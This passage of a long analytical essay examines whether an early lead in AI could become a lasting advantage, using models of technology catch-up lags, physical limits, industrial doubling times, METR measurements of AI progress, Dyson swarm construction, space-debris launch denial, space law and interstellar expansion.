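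This correction does not directly refute his 2025 argument, because it applies when the leader produces only a small part of the progress it uses. In an intelligence explosion inside one company, the company's own AI might make nearly all the discoveries, leaving little public research for the laggards to use. A six-month lag could then stay at six months while the technology gap grew. But if AI companies compete to sell their systems abroad, as Davidson expects, much of the new knowledge will reach the laggards while it is still useful, and the lag will shrink.

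### Why poorer countries may adopt late even without secrecy

Countries can also lag because new machines still cost more than the workers they would replace. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, models this for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. In the model, the economy consists of many tasks, from driving trucks to filing taxes, and firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. As machines get cheaper, they take over the easy tasks first and then harder ones. The share of tasks that machines do rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In the central scenario, this rise takes fifteen years and increases growth in the leading economies from 2% to 18% a year. The 18% figure comes from a published scenario of full automation and is not an estimate from data.

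The same fall in costs produces the lag. Machines cost more to use in a poor country, because loans are expensive, power is unreliable and engineers are scarce. Workers are also cheaper, though by less than wages suggest. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle does, but also gets through fewer accounts. Machines therefore have to become cheaper still before a firm in a poor country will switch. Let r be the cost of machines relative to labour in the poor country, divided by the same ratio in the leading economies. If machine costs halve every h years, the poor country automates each task later by

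lag = h × log₂(r)

If r is 10 and costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years. If costs halve every year, the lag is a little over three years. A faster fall in costs speeds up automation in the leading economies and also shortens the lag, so the lag remains the same fraction of the whole transition.

Latham-Proença checks the ten-year figure against earlier technologies, using estimates by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. Slow-adopting countries got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast-adopting ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. Even after adoption, non-Western countries used the technologies that Comin and Mestieri studied only 47% as intensively, on average, as Western countries did. Latham-Proença adds a few years for this lower use to reach ten, but also takes lags of fifteen or twenty years seriously.

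The cost of the delay depends on how much AI raises growth. If it adds B to the annual growth rate and arrives D years late, income ends up smaller by a factor of e^(B × D) than it would have been without the delay. With the central increase of 16 percentage points, the results are:

| Lag | Income without the delay ÷ income with it |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 5 |
| 15 years | 11 |
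| 20 years | 25 |

These figures compare a poor country with itself under two assumptions, rather than with America. They also depend on full automation. If machines took over only half the tasks that people now do, growth would peak at 7.7%, and a ten-year lag would reduce income by a factor of about 1.8.

Faster technical progress shortens the lag but can also raise the leader's extra growth. If machine costs halved every year instead of every three years, the lag would fall to 3.3 years and the gap to a factor of 1.7. But if the extra growth also tripled, from 16 to 48 percentage points, the gap would return to a factor of 5. As in Nelson and Phelps's model, the gap stays the same if copying speeds up only as much as growth does.

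The ten-year lag is an average for low- and middle-income countries other than China, which Latham-Proença counts among the leaders, so we can infer little from it about how long America could stay ahead of China. Past lags also may not apply to AI. Firms might adopt AI sooner if the profits were enormous, but profits alone would not supply missing engineers or power stations.

In Latham-Proença's model, a permanent increase in growth widens the gap until the poor country has received all of the increase. The gap then remains, because both sides keep growing at the same high rate. If the increase fades instead, the leading economies slow down first, and the gap closes while the poor country is still receiving the last of the increase. The gap would close this way at technological maturity if poor countries eventually automated as fully as rich ones. Latham-Proença warns that they might not,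 because differences in institutions, ownership or equipment could make their gains permanently smaller as well as later.

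## How long the leader's advantage would last before growth stops

The leader's advantage lasts until the leader has run out of improvements and the laggards have had time to reach the same level. If that took two years, the leader would have little time to turn a lead in technology into a permanent holding of resources. If instead the ceiling were forty doublings away and technology kept doubling every thirty years, the leader would keep improving for 1,200 years, and the laggards would catch up too late to matter to anyone alive today.

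The number of doublings inside the window matters as well as the number of years. Machines that build more machines could expand about 4,000-fold in one year of monthly doublings, while a parliament might spend that year debating a single treaty. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this mismatch by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A short window could therefore still be dangerous for laggards, although the leader's officials would have just as little time to think.

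### The distance to the limits

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates, in orders of magnitude, how much AI can still improve. Each order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings.

For software, a person needs about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to learn what an adult knows, by the note's estimate. Training GPT-6, which did not exist at the time, is assumed to take 10²⁹. If such a model were about as capable as a person, it would be 100,000 times less efficient at learning, a gap of five orders of magnitude. Human learning is also far from ideal, because people spend little of their lives studying and brains have biological limits. Allowing for this adds another four to ten orders, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12. The total depends heavily on the assumed size of the training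 run. If 10²⁶ operations were enough to match a person, the first gap would shrink from five orders to two, and the midpoint from 12 to 9.

The estimate for chips has a firmer basis in physics. At room temperature, a joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits, a bound called Landauer's limit. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one must erase at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 3 million times as many as today's chips perform. Chips of the present kind would reach their own limit after roughly a 200-fold improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle exceed Landauer's limit.

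Energy is the remaining constraint. By the same estimates, sunlight on Earth could supply around 3,000 times the energy the economy now uses, and collectors in space could multiply that supply by a billion. AI could grow faster than the energy supply for a while, because its chips use only 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that share could grow a hundredfold.

The table turns these distances into years at three constant speeds.

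| What improves | Room to grow | Doublings | At one a year | At one every three months | At one a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | 1 trillion-fold | 40 | 40 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips of the present kind | 200-fold | 7.6 | 8 years | 1.9 years | 8 months |
| Chips, up to Landauer's limit | 3 million-fold | 21.5 | 22 years | 5.4 years | 1.8 years |
| Energy use on Earth | 3,000-fold | 11.6 | 12 years | 2.9 years | 1 year |
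| Energy use in the Solar System | a further 1 billion-fold | 30 | 30 years | 7.5 years | 2.5 years |

Better software and chips raise A, the output from each unit of resources, while more energy raises R. The first three rows are therefore relevant to how long the leader's technology can keep improving, and the last two to how long its economy can keep expanding afterwards. Some other technologies that contribute to A, such as solar panels, have far less room to improve.

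Growth has the least room on Earth. A 3,000-fold increase in energy use would require covering most of the planet, including the oceans, with highly efficient solar panels. A hundredth of that level would still be thirty times present use, but an economy that doubled every year would reach it in five years, so a leader that wanted to keep growing would soon have to expand beyond Earth.

### Whether progress would keep its pace

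No real technology is likely to keep doubling at a constant rate until it reaches its limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two paths for the efficiency of AI training over a decade. In the moderate one, efficiency doubles every year and uses up three of the twelve orders of magnitude. In the rapid one, AI improves its own software, and efficiency rises eightfold a year and uses up nine. They also expect the largest training runs to hit limits on power and other inputs after growing another 10,000-fold, probably within ten years. Physical expansion could therefore stall long before chips approach Landauer's limit.

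Which of these paths AI progress follows depends on how much progress extra research produces. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, report a best estimate of 1.2 doublings of software performance for each doubling of research input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the figure is above one, each improvement adds enough AI research to make the next one come sooner, while if it is below one, each improvement takes longer than the last.

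A small difference in this number has an enormous effect over forty doublings. Suppose AI research effort grows in proportion to software performance, and the first doubling takes three months. If every doubling of cumulative research yields r doublings of performance, each doubling of performance takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before:

- At r = 1.2, each takes 11% less time than the last, and all forty take about 2.3 years.
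- At r = 0.8, each takes 19% more time than the last, and all forty take about 1,350 years.

At the lower figure, the leader would have completed about twelve doublings after ten years and would need two years for the next one. Laggards that copied at a steady pace could come close to a leader moving that slowly, even with most of the possible improvements still undiscovered, so the leader would not have a thousand-year window. At the higher figure, the window would be short, but the gap during it would be very large. In practice r would probably fall as software approached its limit, so the last few doublings would take longer than in this simple version.

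Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that software progress would accelerate by itself. They raise it to 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to 90% if robots also build the chip factories. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

### How fast factories could double

An intelligence explosion could happen in data centres, but an industrial explosion would face longer delays because it needs mines, power stations and machine tools. Training a leading AI model takes about three months, according to Davidson and colleagues. Putting a new chip technology into existing factories and printing a large stock of chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. AI might shorten all of these delays, but software would still have a long head start over industry.

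*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how fast industry could grow. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, used the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore needed to make a given amount of aluminium. He replaced human workers with robots and chips, which the economy also had to produce, and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow. Its doubling time was about a year, or under two years when he included the time that construction takes.

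The present economy grows far more slowly than an automated one would, mainly because it has no workers for additional factories. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. An automated economy could put nearly everything into expansion. Binder calculates that it would double every twenty months even if it reinvested only half its output. Robots and their chips make up a small part of total production, so even a tenfold increase in their cost would barely change the result.

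This matches the yearly doubling that Davidson originally expected, which is somewhat reassuring. But both figures are for an economy that already has its robots, and the real economy would first have to build them. In Binder's model of the transition, total output takes several years to double because machine tools are scarce and power stations are expensive. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then doubles again in another two.

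Robot production is also far from doubling every year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot, and concludes that output can't rise much above current trends until new factories open. The current supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, would cap production of humanoid robots at about 500,000 a year. That is thirty times current output, or five doublings, so a leader whose production doubled every month would reach the cap in five months. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise this cap as demand grows.

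Raw materials are a weaker constraint. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so ores could become much more expensive without slowing the economy much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Tasks that only people can do would also limit growth, but only after the economy had grown much larger. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, because everyone who had been doing the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one.

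These calculations assume that production methods stay as they were in 2017, but Davidson and MacAskill expect them to change a great deal. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they describe an industrial explosion in which AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that can build copies of themselves, and finally makes things atom by atom. They discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. Such speeds are possible, since duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in a few days using sunlight and dissolved nutrients. But duckweed doesn't need a chip factory to reproduce, and nobody knows how long it would take to design industrial machinery that reproduces so easily. The yearly figure is the better guide to the first few doublings, and the weekly one may apply only once the leader is close to maturity.

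### Why it matters whether the two explosions overlap

Suppose two countries have equally large industries, and the leader gets AI that can run factories six months before the laggard does. If industry doubles once a year, the leader's is 1.4 times as large as the laggard's by the time the laggard starts. The same six-month lead makes it 4 times as large if industry doubles every three months, and 64 times as large if it doubles every month.

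If the intelligence explosion finishes first, most industrial growth happens after the laggard has comparable AI. The leader's head start of 1.4 to 1 could then be worth less than the laggard's other advantages; a laggard that began with 1.5 times as many factories would still be ahead. Davidson and colleagues think that an explosion confined to software would probably start in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. One that depended on robots and factories might favour China and the Gulf states, which have strong industrial bases and looser regulation. A country that was slower to build advanced AI could therefore still be faster at building factories with it, as Davidson and MacAskill also discuss.

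If the explosions overlap, as Kokotajlo expects, the leader's factories multiply while only the leader has the AI to run them well. For the explosions to overlap, new designs would have to shorten industrial doubling times within months of their invention, even though factories take time to build. The table lists construction delays and power shortages in the real economy, which are evidence against this happening in the first year or two. The case for overlap depends on AI finding ways around them.

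### A company with nine months

In Davidson's essay for Forethought, a company with $1 trillion of physical capital has nine months to overtake the rest of the world, which has $400 trillion. Whether it can do so depends heavily on the industrial doubling time.

| Company's capital doubles every | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
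| three months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |
| two years | $1.3 trillion | 17 years |

The company's capital must double about 8.6 times to pass the rest of the world, however fast it grows, so if it doubled once a year, the company would need a monopoly lasting more than eight years. Starting with more money would do little to make up for slower growth. Even with $10 trillion, the company would have to double its capital every seven weeks to pass the rest of the world in nine months.

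Even in the monthly case, the company succeeds narrowly, and only because the calculation holds everyone else's capital fixed. If the rest of the world doubled its capital once a year, it would have about $673 trillion after nine months, and the company would fall short. The company would overtake it about two weeks later, but by then its rivals would have comparable AI. The company's government would also have to let it acquire an industrial base with obvious military uses, and Davidson thinks the government would have very strong reasons to intervene.

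Better AI, the reason for Davidson's later, more optimistic view, makes a short doubling time easier to believe, but the first generation of machines would still take time to build. Doubling every month from the first day remains the least plausible part of the example.

### The pace of progress in late 2026

AI research is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original measurements, mostly of software tasks, the time horizon doubled every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue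 on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

When the time horizon doubles, technology and output don't necessarily double too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that most jobs involve other people and less definite measures of success, whereas the test tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend itself looks solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3.

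Performance on everyday research is much weaker. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with data from inside AI companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If this length doubles every four months, a constant factor of 33 would mean a delay of only about twenty months, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure has grown much more slowly than the benchmarks would suggest. Models are similarly weak at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The newest models do come closer than those of a year ago.

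More direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect that in 2027 a company would probably do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human team and no AI.

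If the twofold speedup applied fully to software efficiency, the window would be much shorter. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the earlier trend at about threefold a year, which would cover twelve orders of magnitude in 25 years. At twice that pace, the same gain would take about 13 years.

The wider economy shows nothing comparable. American output and output per hour are both growing by a few per cent a year, and at that rate output would take about two decades or more to double. This slow growth is consistent with both the sceptics' view of AI and growth and an industrial explosion that is about to start. In Binder's model, investors first bid up the price of machinery and construction work, and total output takes years to double even after AI can do every job.

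## Whether a first mover could claim the Solar System and what lies beyond

An economy that has used up the sunlight reaching Earth can keep growing only by collecting the light that misses Earth. The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors in separate orbits around the Sun. The collectors would weigh too much to launch from Earth, so a country would send a small set of machines to a planet or asteroid. The machines would turn rock into collectors and use the collectors' power to mine more rock and build more machines. If one country got most of the way through this process before the others began, it could in principle control nearly all the energy in the Solar System.

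### How long a swarm would take to build

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how long machines would need to take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm. Mercury is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Apart from full automation, they assume that:

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight that falls on them as usable power.
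- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning mined material into working collectors in the right orbits takes five years.

A full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would cover an area about 80 million times that of Earth's surface. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over that area, would make a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

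A rough version of the calculation shows why growth is so fast. The first square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight and delivers 3, of which 0.3 goes into lifting rock. That raises about a million tonnes a year, enough for roughly 130 square kilometres of new collectors. Each square kilometre therefore powers the construction of about 670 more in a five-year cycle. Six cycles, or about thirty years, would produce more than the 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres the swarm needs. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the work would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet's mass leaving in the last four years.

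The five years are a processing delay, not a doubling time. Growing from one square kilometre of panels to a full swarm requires 55 doublings, which would take 275 years at five years each. The size of the first installation matters little, since starting with 670 square kilometres instead of one would save only about five years.

Other designs grow far more slowly. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* describes one based around Mars that could, within fifty years, match the world's 2019 power consumption of 18.35 terawatts, which is less than one twenty-trillionth of the Sun's output.

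Heat is the most serious objection to the 31-year figure. Near the end, the swarm would beam much of the Sun's power back to Mercury to run the mines. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that if all that power turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away as fast as it arrived. Rock melts at around 2,000 kelvin, and no material stays solid much above 4,000.

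A surface of area A at temperature T radiates at most σAT⁴ watts, where σ is a physical constant, so the temperature that the machines can bear limits how fast they can work. Lifting all of Mercury takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the machines release as much heat as the energy they put into lifting, the limits are:

| Temperature of Mercury's surface | Time to lift the whole planet | Time to lift 1% of it |
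|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,600 years | 230 years |
| 2,000 K | 850 years | 14 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 2.8 years |
| 4,000 K | 53 years | 11 months |

Armstrong and Sandberg assume less efficient machinery, which could take up to nine times as long. The last column suggests that lighter collectors could shorten this time. If they were a hundred times lighter, the builders would need only 1% of Mercury. This seems possible, because Armstrong and Sandberg expect most of each collector to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The asteroid belt could also supply much of the material. It has only about 0.7% of Mercury's mass, but small, scattered bodies lose heat much more easily than a planet. A few decades therefore remains a reasonable estimate for a swarm of light collectors, provided the machines can copy themselves without help from Earth.

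### The case for a first-mover advantage

Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, builds on this calculation in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay. Stone writes that one actor could take control of humanity's long-term future at three points: on Earth, through AI or self-replicating machines; in the Solar System, through a Dyson swarm; or in the galaxy, by settling other stars first. Stone gives about a 70% chance that events on Earth will decide the outcome, about a 30% chance that the swarm will, and almost no chance that settling the galaxy will. Construction of the swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060 and take twenty to sixty years, though Stone describes that range as a subjective opinion.

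The argument depends on exponential growth magnifying a head start. In Stone's example, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after 36 years, when the first mover's swarm is nearly complete. A fivefold lead is 2.3 doublings, or a head start of about a year and a half at the average pace in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation. Stone suggests that the first mover could then use lasers or missiles to destroy its rival's collectors, but admits that it is unclear how.

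A swarm that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would collect about 20 billion times the energy the world consumed over the same length of time in 2019, or supply 7 billion times as much if its collectors deliver a third of the light they receive. Stone's figure of 700 million is ten times too low. But Stone is right that an actor with a thousandth of a swarm has completed more than 80% of the doublings needed to reach a full one, since only ten of the 55 remain.

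By Stone's estimate, the cost of catching up rises from 80 times the leader's initial investment after four years to 150 times after five, so secrecy would be valuable. Stone thinks a first mover might hide its work for a while. Collectors about a millimetre thick are nearly invisible from Earth when edge-on, and a mining operation on the far side of the Sun would be out of sight. A company could also plausibly claim that its collectors were there to power an asteroid mine. Stone gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could keep the work hidden, and even then only briefly. A telescope in a different orbit could see both the far side of the Sun and the faces of the collectors, and any government that took the threat seriously could afford one.

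### Replies to the three-stage argument

One commenter on Stone's essay thinks that construction could go much faster. Mercury's mass is about 10²³ kilograms, so a mining colony of a million tonnes would have to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁴, or 47 doublings. At one doubling a month, that takes about four years. Stone agreed that the five-year delay is very conservative for machines designed by advanced AI, and said that processing might take only days or weeks. A scarce material, such as the argon that ion engines use as propellant, might then limit the speed of construction.

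The same commenter doubts that rivals with the necessary technology would wait even a year to start. Machines that can multiply in space can presumably multiply on Earth too, so waiting would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

Stone answered that rivals might still hold back. They might be fighting for survival on Earth, unwilling to spend the money, or unaware of what was happening, and the first mover might already have mines and factories in space. These are all possible, but the commenter's point is strong when rivals can see one another and have equally good machines, and much weaker if the laggards do not have the machines yet.

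Another commenter finds the schedule implausible. The organisations now studying how to mine asteroids or beam power are small, separate and short of funds, which the commenter likens to a medieval blacksmith next to a modern battery factory. A programme larger than Apollo might close that gap quickly, but it would hardly be secret. This objection is persuasive when applied to a private company working quietly with today's technology, but weaker when applied to a country that has already been through an intelligence explosion.

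Davidson suspects that growth on Earth could settle the contest first, and the numbers give this some support. Energy use on Earth could grow about 3,000-fold, whereas a bloc that starts with 60% of output under hyperbolic growth needs to grow only 16-fold to reach 90%. The leader might therefore be dominant before it launched any mining robots. But it would still need space to keep that position, so the two stages are less like alternatives than Stone's percentages suggest.

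### Keeping others on Earth

A leader that stopped everyone else from leaving Earth could create the winner-takes-all dynamic that Davidson's Forethought essay leaves open. *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough Forethought research note by Fin Moorhouse, considers an actor that sets up a self-sustaining base in space and then fills low orbits with debris.

The average number of destructive collisions per launch is

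C = n × s × v × T

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per unit of volume, s is the rocket's cross-section, v is its speed relative to the fragments and T is the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e^(−C). At present C is about one in two million, mainly because a rocket crosses the crowded orbits in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays there for years. Moorhouse compares this to running across a motorway instead of driving along it for days.

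An accidental chain reaction of collisions would therefore pose little threat to rockets leaving Earth, though it could ruin low orbits for satellites. In a very pessimistic case, with fifty times as much mass in orbit, C rises to 0.25. Deliberately released debris could be far denser. The table shows how many rockets would survive, with and without shielding that stops 99% of otherwise fatal hits.

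| Destructive collisions per launch, without shielding | Rockets that survive unshielded | Rockets that survive with shielding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 100 | practically none | 37% |

At ten collisions per launch, a country would need to launch about 15,000 unshielded rockets for an even chance that at least one got through. With shielding, it would probably need only one. The shielding looks feasible. A thin outer sheet shatters each fragment, and a wall behind it stops the pieces. Moorhouse estimates that the wall would need less than seven millimetres of aluminium, and a rocket's tanks are already about five millimetres thick. Debris designed to pierce the shield without shattering would be harder to stop.

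The attacker would also have to keep replacing its debris, since small fragments soon fall out of low orbits. The debris would destroy the attacker's own satellites there along with everyone else's. Launching it from a base on the Moon would avoid interference from Earth, but slowing it with repeated passes through the upper atmosphere would take three to six months, giving others time to respond. Forethought concludes that the contest probably favours the escaping rockets. In the discussion of *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, Moorhouse adds that the danger looks much smaller than it did before the investigation, though other ways of blocking launches might work much better.

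Those other ways include sabotaging launch sites and shooting down rockets as they climb. A leader with weapons in orbit might be able to stop every launch on Earth, but this would be open warfare and would risk the nuclear retaliation that a peaceful claim to sunlight is supposed to avoid.

States have cooperated before to protect access to space. *Space Security* describes how an American nuclear test at an altitude of 400 kilometres disabled six satellites in 1962, four of them American, one British and one Soviet. All three countries saw the danger they shared, and the next year they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in space. A leader that no longer needed low orbits would have less reason to sign such a treaty.

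### Sharing the Sun

A leader could exclude others from the Sun's energy without keeping them on Earth if it collected the sunlight before they did. It would have to occupy the orbits or intercept the light, because it could not use up the raw material. Even a swarm of solar collectors made from all of Mercury would leave the other planets untouched.

Collisions make crowded orbits hard to share. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates how long a swarm of collectors would survive on random, unsteered orbits. A swarm dense enough to catch all of the Sun's light would destroy itself within about one orbit, or roughly a year at Earth's distance. *Dust to Dust* (2026) adds that the destruction begins as soon as orbits start to cross, because fragments from each collision smash more collectors. A swarm that covered only 1% of the sky around the Sun would last about a hundred times longer, but its owners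 would still have to steer it. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this manageable, because suitable arrangements of orbits exist and the collectors would have plenty of energy for small corrections.

Two owners would therefore need common traffic rules. That need could help a first mover, which would choose its orbits before anyone else and could treat a latecomer's collectors as a hazard. It could also help the latecomer, because a few thousand well-placed objects would let it threaten to start a chain reaction of collisions that would ruin a far more valuable swarm. The leader might so prefer to give the latecomer a share of the sunlight in return for its cooperation.

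Another difficulty, which Stone raises, is that one owner could put collectors closer to the Sun and shade another's. The collector area needed to catch all the sunlight is proportional to the square of the distance from the Sun, so a swarm at a tenth of Mercury's distance would need only a hundredth of the area. Competitors would move inwards until their equipment overheated. A black plate facing the Sun settles at about 530 kelvin at Mercury's distance and about 1,700 kelvin at a tenth of that distance, close to the melting point of iron. Ordinary solar panels would fail at much lower temperatures, but mirrors would absorb less heat.

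Stone concludes that shading makes a lasting balance between several owners less likely. That may be right, but shading does not clearly favour whoever arrived first. If a latecomer with better materials could take the light with a hundredth of the equipment, the first mover would lose nearly all the value of its enormous investment unless it could keep the latecomer out by force. The advantage would then go to the actor with the better technology or the stronger defences.

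Defending a claim would mean watching the whole region inside the swarm. A signal takes more than six minutes to cross Mercury's orbit, so local defences would have to act without waiting for orders. A leader with millions of times Earth's present power supply might need only a small fraction of it for this. Defence would be much harder early on, when the leader had only a few thousand collectors and the laggards could still reach them with ordinary rockets.

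### What the law allows

The main legal obstacle to claiming space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which every major space power has joined. Article II forbids countries from appropriating outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means", so the United States, for example, cannot legally annex Mercury. Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, so a government cannot escape its obligations by leaving the work to a private firm.

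The treaty does not state whether someone who digs up part of an asteroid may keep it. In 2015, the United States passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which allows American citizens and companies to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" the resources they extract from space. The law also declares that the United States is not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. Critics reply that using up an asteroid amounts to appropriating it, because an asteroid, unlike a fish population, cannot recover.

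The Artemis Accords, which America and seven partners signed in 2020, take the same position, stating that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also provide for temporary "safety zones", areas around an operation where others should coordinate before acting. The Accords are not a binding treaty. More than fifty countries have signed them, but China and Russia have not. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have made the resources of the Moon and other bodies in the Solar System the common heritage of humanity, but none of the three largest space powers joined it.

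The text of Article II has not changed, but governments have recently begun to talk differently about arriving first. In 2025 NASA's acting administrator called for a nuclear reactor on the Moon and warned that the first country to build one might declare a keep-out zone around it. The Belfer Center's *New Space Race* describes the Moon's south pole, which probably has water ice, as the focus of competition between America and China, and argues that reaching such places first can bring influence over later access. A United Nations working group, whose mandate runs to 2027, has been drafting principles for the use of space resources.

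None of these rules was written with a Dyson swarm in mind. Stone considers one legal at present because American law lets companies mine asteroids, Japanese and American probes have brought back samples without serious dispute, and a NASA probe orbiting the Sun already runs on sunlight. A collector in orbit occupies no territory, and Article I lets all countries use space freely. But if one country intercepted so much sunlight that none was left for others, they could argue that it had appropriated the Sun "by means of use", though no court has decided such a case.

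Even a clear ban might not bind a leader for long, because any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice. The ban would mainly help by making other countries more likely to step in early, which is the benefit MacAskill and Moorhouse see in clear rules.

### Expansion at a speed limit

Beyond the Solar System, growth becomes slower in percentage terms, whatever technology an actor has. Nothing travels faster than light, so an actor that expands in every direction at speed v can have reached only a sphere of radius vt after t years. Its volume is

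V = (4/3)π(vt)³

If resources are spread evenly, the amount reached after t years of expansion grows with the cube of t. Its growth rate is then 3/t a year, and doubling it takes another 0.26t years.

| Time since expansion began | Growth rate | Time to double again |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30% a year | 2.6 years |
| 100 years | 3% a year | 26 years |
| 1,000 years | 0.3% a year | 260 years |
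| 1 million years | 0.0003% a year | 260,000 years |

The first row is only a mathematical illustration, because the nearest star is more than four light-years away. Within the Milky Way, growth slows further once the sphere's diameter exceeds the thickness of the galaxy's disc, because expansion can then continue in only two dimensions. Hyperbolic growth, which on Earth let the larger economy extend its lead, is impossible at this scale.

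A head start can still decide who owns everything. Suppose the leader sets out ten years before the laggard and both expand outward at the same speed. After a thousand years, the leader's sphere is only 3% larger by volume than the laggard's, and the ratio between the two keeps approaching one. But the leader has reached every star in both spheres first, so if the first to arrive keeps each system, the laggard gets nothing.

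This result depends on equal speeds. If the leader travels at speed v₁ and a faster laggard leaves τ years later at speed v₂, the laggard overtakes at a distance of

τ × v₁v₂ / (v₂ − v₁)

with speeds as fractions of the speed of light and distance in light-years. For a ten-year head start:

| Leader's speed | Laggard's speed | Distance at which the laggard overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 80% | 13 light-years |
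| 80% | 99% | 42 light-years |
| 98% | 99% | 970 light-years |
| 99% | 99% | never |

An actor that rushes out with slow ships would win a few dozen stars and lose the rest. Leaving first gives a lasting advantage only if the ships are already near technological maturity, close to the best that physics allows. Even then, the leader must be able to keep what it reaches, which depends on whether holding a star system takes far fewer resources than capturing one.

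### How much energy the launches would take

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a completed swarm could launch all the probes in hours. If the launches took centuries instead, a leader might fail to reach every system first. Each probe would carry a self-copying machine, or replicator, which would land on an asteroid or planet and build whatever it needed there. Giant electromagnetic guns around the Sun would accelerate the probes, so they would need fuel only to slow down. The table shows, for each speed, how long the swarm's whole output would be needed to launch probes to every galaxy within reach.

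| Rocket used for slowing down | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

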